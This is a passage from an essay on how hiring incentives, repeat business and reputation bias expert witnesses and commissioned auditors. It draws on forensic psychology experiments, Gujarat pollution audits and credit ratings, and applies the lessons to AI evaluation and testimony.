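Outside the courts, there may be no opposing side to hire its own expert. If a developer considered nine testing firms and hired the one least worried about its model, the regulator would receive an estimate of about 0.1, with no opposing estimate of 0.9 to suggest that experts disagree.

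Experts' existing views can also affect whom they are willing to work for. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was legal which side they would work for in a capital case. Of the 206 who answered, 140 would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would work for none of them. Another 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. The 18 were more strongly opposed to the death penalty than the 140 who would work for anyone. Because the 42 who refused all such work were also more opposed than the 140, though by a smaller margin, the experts available to courts were somewhat more accepting of executions than the profession as a whole.

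Neal asked respondents what they would do, not what they had done, and about two-thirds said they were willing to work for either side. But her survey shows that a lawyer could end up with a sympathetic expert without looking for one. The same could happen in a lawsuit against an AI company if researchers who thought the company had behaved well declined to work for the plaintiff.

### The Murrie experiment

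The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini first looked for allegiance in real trials. In 23 Texas sexual violence cases, experts hired by the prosecution gave offenders higher psychopathy scores than experts hired by the defence did. Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, puts the gap at about one standard deviation. Selection could have caused this large difference, since prosecutors may have hired evaluators they knew tended to give high scores.

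Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues then ran an experiment, published in 2013, that took the choice away from both the lawyers and the experts. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two common risk tests. In return, the participants agreed to come back later and score case files at $100 each for what they thought was a real legal client. The researchers trained 118 people from 15 states, and 108 returned.

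Each expert met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and tailored his talk to each group. He also hinted at possible further paid work, according to the team's project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. The researchers had assigned the sides at random, and all the experts scored the same files from real past cases. Only four guessed that the job was fake. Short puts the final sample at 99.

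For one of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), an evaluator judges traits such as lack of remorse and gives a score out of 40. The other, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and past convictions. On the three main files, the prosecution group's average PCL-R score was about three points higher than the defence group's. Short gives the effect sizes as 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert 65 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the side made no difference. The Static-99R effects were smaller, at 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations, and were not statistically significant.

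A court usually hears one expert from each side, so the researchers also compared every possible pair of prosecution and defence experts. In 29 per cent of pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. A gap this large can matter a great deal because evaluators commonly treat a score of 30 or more as a sign of danger.

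Selection is very unlikely to have caused these differences, because the experts were assigned to sides at random. Different evidence could not have caused them, because both groups read the same files. The scores also did not track the experts' experience, specialty or attitude to sex offenders. Both groups earned the same amount, so the fee alone can't explain the gap. But the experiment does not show why the experts took sides. They could have absorbed the lawyer's view of the case, felt part of a team or hoped for the extra work he had hinted at. Without a group working for a neutral client, the experiment also cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

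Murrie said that not every expert showed the effect and that most people in the field really do try to be objective, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Still, they were not good at noticing their own bias. In follow-up surveys, everyone agreed that allegiance was a problem in their profession, but most thought they were relatively free of it themselves. Public employees blamed private practitioners, and older clinicians blamed younger ones. An expert's sincere assurance that her client did not influence her is therefore weak evidence that she was not influenced.

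The gap may be wider in real cases. Palo Alto University's *Rapid Growth of PCL-R Use in U.S. Courts* reports a seven-point difference between the scores of prosecution and defence evaluators in court cases, compared with three points in the experiment. This suggests that the experiment's 15-minute meeting does not capture everything that happens in litigation. It does not show how much of the extra four points comes from selection, because the court cases involved different offenders, and real experts spend far longer with the lawyers and may see different evidence.

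### What later experiments found

Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter tested 100 specialists in how questioning can distort a witness's memory. They randomly told each specialist that either the prosecution or the defence wanted a review of a police interview with a five-year-old girl who might have been abused. Some read an interview full of suggestive questions, and others read a much better one. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, specialists who read the better interview planned to stress points that helped the side that had approached them, but those who read the suggestive one did not. The title has this result backwards, since McAuliff and Arter concluded that allegiance is more likely when the evidence is *not* blatantly flawed. The side had no significant effect on how the specialists rated the girl's accuracy or the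 quality of the interview, so it seems to have changed what they would tell a jury more than what they believed.

Experiments with students have had mixed results. Sauerland and colleagues (2020), in *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions*, ran three experiments in which students assessed an abuse allegation after reading a letter from a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. The students tended to favour the side that had written to them, even when told to look for evidence on both sides. Arbiyah and colleagues (2023), in *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims’ statements*, then used very similar letters with 205 students and found no sign of this bias. However, they ran their experiment online, almost half of the participants dropped out, and many of the others could not say which side had hired them,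 so were unlikely to favour it. The researchers also suggested that students in Belgium and the Netherlands, where judges lead the search for the truth, may be less inclined to take sides than people used to adversarial courts.

The most recent test, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), had mixed results. The researchers asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an abuse allegation for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but they leaned in the expected direction, averaging about 20 out of 100 for the defence's experts and 27 for the alleged victim's. The study had fewer participants than planned, so it may have missed a modest effect. The defence's experts put significantly more stress on evidence against the allegation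 than the alleged victim's experts did, though the difference was small. Half of the participants used a structured method, checking each piece of evidence against three rival explanations, but this made no significant difference.

Short also reports finding allegiance among 82 students, but those in the prosecution and defence groups had read a finished expert report that took a side. The study therefore tests whether a partisan report persuades its readers. This matters for juries, but it does not replicate Murrie's result.

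The experiments with practising experts deserve the most weight, because those people had professional habits and reputations to protect. Together they suggest that allegiance to the hiring side has a real, moderate effect that varies with the task. No large study seems to have repeated Murrie's full deception with working professionals, so the three-point estimate rests on one experiment. Results since then have been mixed, which is a reason not to treat that estimate as a constant.

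In both the McAuliff and the German experiments, an expert's side affected which evidence they stressed but had no significant effect on their ratings, which suggests looking beyond the final rating. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that how they reported and interpreted scores on the same test differed with the side they usually worked for. The survey can't separate the effect of working for a side from each side's choice of evaluators who already favored it, but it shows that an objective test leaves room for partisanship in the write-up.

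### The 3M expert's prompts

Outsiders almost never see how a hired expert writes a report. US federal rules generally protect drafts from disclosure, along with much of what experts and lawyers write to each other. A Texas lawsuit against the manufacturer 3M produced an exception in 2026.

The case arose from a 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, that killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Federal investigators traced it to a worn and badly fitted hose that had leaked flammable gas. Homeowners alleged that 3M had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired an expert to defend its work, and he used ChatGPT to write large parts of his report. In one prompt revealed in the litigation, he asked for "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" (Koebler, 2026, *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*). In another, he told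 the chatbot to "show how 3M is 0% at fault" for the explosion. CBS News reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed ChatGPT had produced more than 80 per cent of the report.

The prompts read like instructions from an advocate. The expert gave the chatbot the conclusion most favorable to 3M and asked it for an argument to support it. An expert still deciding how to divide the blame would have asked what 3M should have done, or what the strongest evidence against the company was.

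The prompts don't show how he came to hold that opinion. He might have studied the gas detectors for weeks, decided that 3M had done nothing wrong, and only then asked for help with the writing. In that case, his drafting was partisan, but he already believed the conclusion. Or he might have adopted the conclusion because 3M was paying him. One case also can't show how common this is. Lawyers and journalists noticed his prompts because they were so blunt, and an expert who typed a neutral question would not have made the news.

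The case does show how a chatbot could make allegiance worse. An expert who writes her own report has to work through the evidence and may find facts that don't fit. If she has a chatbot write a fluent, one-sided report, she can skip that step. But using a chatbot also leaves a record of intentions that an expert might otherwise keep private. In this case, the plaintiffs' lawyers were able to use the expert's requests against him.

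### How far this carries to AI risk

Nobody seems to have given AI researchers the same evidence about a model, told them at random that a developer or its opponent had hired them, and compared their conclusions. Any claim about the size of the allegiance effect in AI testimony is therefore an extrapolation from other fields, mostly forensic psychology.

Murrie told Childress (2013), in *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?*, that the effect was "probably universal" in professions whose members work for one side or the other. His experiment gives some reason to think that AI experts would be more susceptible than his participants. The effect was stronger on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R, and Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* links the difference to the PCL-R's greater need for subjective judgement. In their report on Grantome, his team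 express more concern about expert work with fewer scoring rules than either test has. Much AI testimony is of that kind, since experts have no manual for deciding whether a test result is a harmless glitch or an attempt to get around a restriction.

The lack of agreed measures would also make allegiance harder to detect. Murrie's team could tell that a six-point gap was abnormal because earlier research had established how closely two evaluators normally agree on the PCL-R. If two experts read the same 200 transcripts from an AI model and one finds 4 cases of deception while the other finds 30, a judge has no similar baseline for telling whether the gap reflects who hired them or is normal for any two AI researchers.

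The effect may also be smaller on questions an expert has already addressed in public. Murrie's participants had never heard of the offenders they scored, so they had no earlier opinion to defend. A prominent AI expert often has a long public record. If Stuart Russell had changed his warnings after Musk's lawyers hired him, for example, the change would have been easy to spot. Allegiance is more likely to affect an expert's answers to new questions, such as whether a particular company tested a particular model properly, and those are the questions courts most need help with.

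On the broad question of how dangerous advanced AI is, selection is probably the larger problem, because respected researchers put the chance of a catastrophe anywhere from almost nothing to well over half. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. If lawyers chose one expert from each end of the range of opinion, a court would hear estimates of roughly 1 per cent and 80 per cent. A juror who averaged the two would arrive at about 40 per cent, far above what most of the field believes.

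The evidence applies less directly to commissioned testing and to legislative hearings. In Murrie's experiment, a lawyer preparing for an adversarial case told the experts which side they were on. A developer that hires a testing firm may want to know whether its model is safe, and an embedded evaluator has no opposing party to beat. But embedded evaluators also spend weeks or months with the company's staff, far longer than the 15 minutes that shifted scores in the experiment. It is hard to say which difference matters more. In court, the other side's expert may lean the opposite way, but a regulator who reads a single commissioned report has nothing to compare it with.

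Researchers could test whether being hired by one side changes AI evaluators' conclusions by giving a hundred of them the same transcripts and telling them at random that they were working for the developer, a plaintiff or a court. They could then compare how many problems each group found, how serious it judged them and which ones it put in its summary. The court's group would serve as a baseline for seeing whether the developer's group, the plaintiff's group or both had shifted. The study need not cost much, since the federal grant behind Murrie's experiment was $125,622, a little over half of what Russell reportedly earned from one lawsuit. Keeping the study's purpose secret would be harder. Boccaccini doubted that forensic psychologists would ever believe his team again, and AI evaluation is a much smaller field, where participants would soon discuss the study with each other.

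## Does the hope of repeat work soften findings?

Murrie's experiment could not separate the effect of the lawyer's hint of further paid work from the lawyer's other influences on the experts. Better evidence on the hope of repeat work comes from industries where companies choose and pay the people who check them.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures here are invented. Suppose a testing firm earns $400,000 a year from one developer. It values each later year's income at 0.8 of the year before, partly because the contract could end for unrelated reasons. The future work is then worth:

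$400,000 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = $400,000 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = $1.6 million

The firm has found something worrying in the developer's new model and could describe it harshly or softly. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the developer by 30 percentage points, its expected cost is 0.3 × $1.6 million, or $480,000. But an accident or a leak could expose a soft report. If exposure would cost the firm $2 million, the soft report has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of exposure is below $480,000/$2 million, or 24 per cent.

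The answer depends heavily on how many other clients the firm could find. In a market with hundreds of possible clients, it might replace the developer within a year and lose only next year's fee, which it values at $320,000. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so the firm may be unable to replace a lost client, and the others may hear that it is difficult. However, a developer with few testers to choose from has less power to punish a harsh one.

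| Situation | Expected cost of a harsh report | Softening pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can replace the client within a year | $96,000 | 4.8% |
| The firm cannot replace the client | $480,000 | 24% |
| It cannot replace the client, and two similar clients each become 10 points more likely to leave | $800,000 | 40% |
| It cannot replace the client, but the client has few other testers, so the risk of losing it rises by only 10 points | $160,000 | 8% |

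This assumes the firm cares only about money. Many evaluators would report the problem even if it lost them future work, and few would calculate whether reporting it pays. But a tester who has never made that calculation may still be more comfortable writing "limited" than "concerning" when the contract is up for renewal.

An evaluator that takes no fees but needs access, such as METR, can face the same incentive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that such assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could endanger their access. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have experience of negotiating that access.

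The same calculation applies to a research group that gets $400,000 a year from a foundation worried about catastrophic risk. A reassuring report might lose the group its grant, so the group has an incentive to sound more alarmed than the evidence justifies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. For the factories in this experiment, a private firm visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to find out what would happen under different rules. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions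 and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits.
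- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

The study is persuasive because the engineers repeated the auditors' visits, typically about ten days later, and measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. Towards the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors there. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution under both sets of rules.

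Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings across all the pollutants as within the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they reported 7 per cent of factories as over the limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19 per cent. Honest measurement errors would have scattered readings on both sides of the limit.

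The audits also seemed too cheap to be thorough. Factories under the old system reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost roughly $800 for a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. They concluded that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. A client who wants a particular answer has no reason to pay for thorough work.

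The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of factories just below the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' readings. Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the factory had not chosen them. Because the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, the difference cannot be explained by more honest firms moving to the new system.

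Factories responded by polluting less. Average pollution under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. Capping the highest readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

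The researchers introduced several reforms together in Gujarat, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most or whether separate payment is enough on its own. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depend on each other. If no one checked the work, an auditor paid a higher fee could pocket the difference. Even with checks, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency unless assignment were random. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise.

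The random checks fit the calculation above. The regulator had thought the old reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so an auditor had little reason to fear exposure. If an auditor softened five reports and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

AI testing differs from the Gujarat audits in two ways. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, as many of Gujarat's auditors apparently did, so an equally large improvement is unlikely. AI results are also harder to check, because an engineer can test a chimney again, but a second evaluator can repeat a test only if the developer has kept that version of the model and will let her use it. Even then, a repeat test would catch a false number more easily than an understated description. If 3 trials in 50 produced dangerous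 help, a second team could confirm that count and still disagree with the first about whether to call the result "limited".

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. They once sold their ratings to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged the companies, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's did too, its ratings rose to about the same level, mainly for bonds where it could expect larger fees or where the borrower was weaker.

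Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged large numbers of risky mortgages into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that failed to get a AAA rating from one agency could go to another that would give it. Many of the top-rated securities later collapsed. Some of the bad ratings may have been honest mistakes, because the agencies also used models that badly underestimated the effect of a nationwide fall in house prices.

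Duflo and colleagues summarise two other studies, both from 2011, that separate the effect of business interests from ordinary error. Griffin and Tang examined a single agency's ratings of complicated debt packages and found that the team monitoring existing ratings made more accurate judgments than the team closer to the business side. The gap in accuracy between the teams also predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

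Efing and Hau (2015) found a similar pattern in about 6,500 ratings of packaged debt. Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, and the effect was larger for the most complex deals. An agency that was merely too optimistic would have been just as generous to small clients, so the link to the amount of business is good evidence that clients' value to the agencies influenced the ratings.

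Reputation does seem to have limited some of this. Covitz and Harrison (2003) studied about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and Standard & Poor's and found little sign that the agencies had protected important clients. They concluded that concern for reputation mostly outweighed the conflict of interest. Their study covered ordinary corporate bonds, which thousands of companies issue, so losing one client matters little. Some of those companies default every year, so investors can see which agency was wrong. Mortgage securities came from a much smaller group of banks, were far harder to understand, and rarely defaulted while house prices were rising. Each of those differences makes softening more attractive in the calculation.

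Commissioned testing of advanced AI looks more like rating mortgage securities than rating corporate bonds, because it has few clients and a complicated product, and mistakes may not come to light for years. But issuers paid for most ratings, whereas some leading AI evaluators refuse fees, so the comparison fits them less well than it fits firms that depend on contracts.

More competition may not prevent softer findings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch, a third credit rating agency, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became more generous and less useful for predicting defaults. Brundage and colleagues reasonably want a larger pool of AI auditors, because no small group can have all the expertise the work requires. But if developers continue to choose their own auditors, a larger pool gives them more chances to find a lenient one.

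### Safeguards that leave the company paying

Companies have paid the accountants who audit them for generations, and regulators have tried many ways to make this arrangement safer without abolishing it. Most are harder to use where few people are qualified. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test advanced AI for safety employ only a few hundred people full time.

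One safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income can come from a single client. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries typically set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. The firm in the calculation, with $400,000 from one developer, would need a total income of $4 million under a 10 per cent limit, or about $2.7 million under a 15 per cent limit. An evaluator that worked only for leading AI developers, and earned the same from each, would need ten clients under the first limit and seven under the second. There may not be that many leading developers, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could also work for other kinds of company.

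A strict ceiling would therefore favour large consulting firms over specialists. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many existing assessors as relatively small and at risk of depending on the companies they evaluate, so the ceiling would restrict the assessors it was most meant to protect. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, since *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' conflicts of interest.

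Getting only a small share of income from a client does not guarantee independence either. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million. This was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below any ceiling, but Enron was one of the most important clients of the Houston office that audited it. The people who decide what goes in a report may depend on a client much more than their firm does. For AI, a sensible ceiling on the share of income from one client would apply to the team or office doing the work as well as to the whole firm.

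Shares in the company raise a different problem, because a harsh report could reduce their value even if the auditor never works for the company again. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they have. They don't recommend recusal for the whole team because so many experts own such shares that too few might remain. A former employee of a private company may also be unable to sell at short notice. This compromise is reasonable, but it doesn't cover shares in rival developers, and a lead auditor who owns those could profit from a harsh report.

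Rotation, which forces a company to change auditors after a fixed period, reduces the future income at stake. If the testing firm in the calculation could work for the developer for only three years, it would have two years of fees, worth $576,000, left to lose after its first report. The expected cost of a harsh report would drop from $480,000 to about $173,000, and softening the report would pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 9 per cent.

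Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same factory and each audit team to 15 factories a year. False reporting was still common, probably because an auditor known for leniency could attract other factories when its three years were up. Rotation limits repeat work for one client, but an auditor can still hope for work from the rest of the industry.

In AI, rotation would also lose the kind of inside knowledge that helped METR at Anthropic, because a new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. There are so few evaluators that developers might just swap them with each other. American accounting rules make the lead partner on an audit change every five years but let the firm stay. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favour of rotating whole firms when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, but Congress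 did not adopt the idea. Changing the lead evaluator while keeping some of the team would probably suit AI better than rotating whole organisations too, although the organisation would still want to keep the client.

A job offer can be worth more to an individual evaluator than any contract is to her employer. Cooling-off periods address this by making people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. Some developers may want them anyway to protect trade secrets, a use that Charnock and colleagues list. But a long wait makes evaluation a less attractive career and keeps people with recent inside knowledge away from the work they understand best.

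California has adopted a fairly weak version. Its new law on AI auditors, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits that companies need to comply with state law, and requires auditors to register from 2029. People working on an audit cannot seek or accept a job with the audited company. An audit firm also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matters under review. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2025, would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law dropped that restriction, so an auditor could give a company a favourable report and seek a job there as soon as the audit ends.

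The law bars audits where a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, but reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself rule it out. The law doesn't cap fees or the number of years an auditor can stay, though the state agency that runs the register could add such caps through further standards.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer could avoid a long exclusion by working as subcontractors on a narrow technical question while somebody else leads the audit. They acknowledge that the lead could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and they propose that leads sign their findings, a practice that research has linked to better audits in finance. A signature would at least make clear whose reputation was at risk.

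An auditor who also sells consulting to the company it audits has more business to lose. More than half of what Enron paid Andersen in 2000 was for work other than the audit, and Congress responded to the scandal by restricting the services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. An auditor who gives advice may also have to judge its own work. California's law prohibits auditors from auditing systems they materially designed, built or ran, and Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting.

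The people who find a weakness in an AI system are often the best people to fix it, so completely banning them from doing so could leave a developer with worse help. California sensibly requires an auditor's report to describe measures that would address each problem, where appropriate, so the company still gets useful advice from the audit. But the firm can't build the solution and then return to certify it. A ban on further paid advice would be somewhat less convenient for the developer, but would remove the temptation to write an audit that leads to a larger contract.

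Companies can also pay before anyone knows the result. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment for ratings. This protects the current fee from an unwelcome finding and needs no additional experts, but it does not protect next year's fee. A developer could protect later fees by signing a multi-year contract that barred it from cancelling over the evaluator's findings, although the evaluator might still soften the last report in the hope of a renewal.

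### Witnesses who work mainly for one side

A party expert seldom works for the same injured person twice, so her repeat work comes from lawyers. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 a year testifying against AI companies, all from a few plaintiffs' law firms. With the same 0.8 discount, her future work is worth $800,000. Conceding an important point under cross-examination would cost her $200,000 if it lost her a quarter of that work. An engineer who earns the same amount from developers' lawyers would lose just as much by conceding that a safeguard was inadequate.

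Either engineer would face an opposing lawyer looking for signs of softening or exaggeration. In US federal civil cases, her report must list her cases from the previous four years, so the lawyer can find the transcripts, count how often she appeared for each side and look for contradictions. A commissioned tester faces no opposing lawyer, and nobody routinely makes these checks on a tester's report to a regulator.

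Medical lawsuits offer examples from both sides. In 2005 Janis Jack, a federal judge in Texas, examined claims by about 9,000 people who said they had silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Twelve doctors had diagnosed almost all of them. One withdrew more than 3,600 diagnoses when defence lawyers questioned him, and Jack wrote that the diagnoses had been "manufactured for money". In 2013 the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reported on a Johns Hopkins University radiologist whom coal companies often used to oppose miners' claims for black lung disease. The radiologist, who stood by his readings, had read X-rays in more than 1,500 cases decided since 2000 and never found the most severe form of the disease, though other doctors had found it in hundreds of those cases.

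These cases show how one-sided a regular witness can become, but not that the hope of more work caused it. The radiologist may have sincerely held an unusually strict view of the disease, and the coal companies may have kept returning to him because of it, which would be a selection effect. The survey of evaluators in sexual violence cases has the same limitation.

A list of past cases can also make an honest expert look partisan. If an AI researcher tells three plaintiffs' lawyers that their cases are weak, they will probably not call her to testify, and those opinions will not appear on her list. A lawyer who asks only how often she testified for plaintiffs will miss those opinions, which are the best evidence of her independence. A better test than counting cases would be whether she applied the same standard to similar systems in different cases, whichever side was paying.

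The safeguards for auditors work poorly for witnesses. According to the CSR Journal's figures, Stuart Russell earned about 20 per cent of his income for the year from Musk's side, which would exceed both of the usual fee ceilings. But an expert in a single large lawsuit has little reason to expect another, so his share of income is a better measure of his current pay than of any hope of repeat work. An expert who earned 5 per cent of her income from each of 15 plaintiffs' firms would stay under the ceilings, even though she depended on plaintiffs' lawyers for three-quarters of it.

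Working for both sides could substitute for rotation, and some experts already do it, but it could be difficult in AI. A researcher who has read a developer's confidential files may be unable to testify against it later, because the court or her contract restricts how she can use what she learned. A large developer could also hire several of the few leading specialists as consultants, partly to keep them away from plaintiffs. If a judge wanted witnesses with experience on both sides, the developer could then prevent it.

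## Does public reputation keep experts accurate?

An expert who expects no more work from a client may still care about her public reputation. Forum AI, which has well-known experts judge how AI models handle politics and breaking news, argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that people who have spent decades building a public name are harder to pressure or buy. It uses no anonymous raters and calls its experts' reputations a "structural safeguard". Forum AI has an interest in this argument because its panel of prominent people sets it apart from rival evaluators.

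In *The problem with punditry*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes sceptics who think famous experts could be less accurate than obscure ones because the media want entertaining and confident guests.

Both claims could be true, because being bought and being wrong are different failings. A journalist can uncover a payment in a few days. Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan within a week of Pirate Wires reporting it. An expert who puts the wrong probability on a distant danger faces no comparable check.

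### When a mistake can damage a reputation

Reputation keeps an expert accurate only if her claims are precise enough to check, someone checks them fairly soon, and listeners remember what she said. Weather forecasters meet these conditions. They make explicit predictions and find out within days whether they were right. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, call them one of the best calibrated professional groups researchers have studied, meaning that when they give rain a 70 per cent chance, it rains about 70 per cent of the time.

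Some testimony about AI can be checked quickly. If a tester tells a committee that a chatbot refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with a weapon, a rival can repeat the test that week. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper introducing a regular survey of AI experts, observes that debates about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to prove wrong. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. He gave no probability, so nobody can score the forecast for accuracy.

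Even a precise forecast of catastrophe is hard to check. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years at 50 per cent, an optimist puts it at 1 per cent, and each assumes the risk stays constant from year to year. Five years pass without a catastrophe. The pessimist would have given that an 84 per cent chance, and the optimist 99.7 per cent. A legislator who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the optimist by only 54 to 46.

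An expert who predicts that nothing will go wrong can keep a good reputation more easily than one who warns of danger, because she appears right until something does go wrong. Precautions can help her too. If a warning leads a company to fix a dangerous flaw and no accident follows, the person who gave the warning may seem to have exaggerated. After a catastrophe severe enough to prove her wrong, people would have more urgent concerns than her reputation.

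Public criticism works when a claim is written down and critics can check it. The organisers of LEAP, the expert survey, first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a reader pointed out that they had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, not how likely rapid progress was. The organisers corrected their report.

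### Why an honest adviser might shade the truth

Concern for reputation can also distort the advice of someone with no bias. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris modelled an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants. The decision maker can't be sure of that, because some advisers are biased and push for one particular decision whatever they know.

Suppose a Senate committee asks a researcher whether a new AI model is safe to release. The senators at first think "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely. They know her tests are right 90 per cent of the time. They also think there is a 70 per cent chance that she is unbiased and a 30 per cent chance that she is a friend of the industry who would say "safe" whatever her tests showed. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Morris's model. If the senators expect an unbiased witness to report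 her results truthfully, her testimony changes their opinion of her as follows.

| What she says | What the senators later learn | Chance they give to her being unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | The model was safe | 68% |
| "Safe" | The model was unsafe | 19% |
| "Safe" | Nothing | 54% |
| "Unsafe" | Any of these | 100% |

The top row comes from comparing the two kinds of witness. When a model is safe, an unbiased witness says so 90 per cent of the time and a biased one always does, so the chance that a witness who correctly calls a model safe is unbiased is (0.7 × 0.9)/(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3), or 68 per cent. The senators therefore trust her slightly less than before, even though she was right. If she had said "unsafe", they would have trusted her completely, even if she had been wrong.

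That trust matters when she returns to testify about another model. If she calls that model safe, senators who are 68 per cent sure they can trust her will think it about 70 per cent likely to be safe, while senators who trust her fully will put it at 90 per cent. She therefore has a reason to call the first model unsafe even when she believes it is safe, so that senators will listen to her honest advice later. But senators who expect this will discount her warning too. Morris shows that if advisers care enough about their future influence, their advice conveys nothing.

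An expert who wants to keep her listeners' trust may shade her testimony away from the bias they suspect. For example, a researcher testifying before a committee that worries about alarmists with philanthropic funding would have a reason to play down a real danger. The problem is worse for questions that nobody can settle, because she can't win back lost trust by being proved right.

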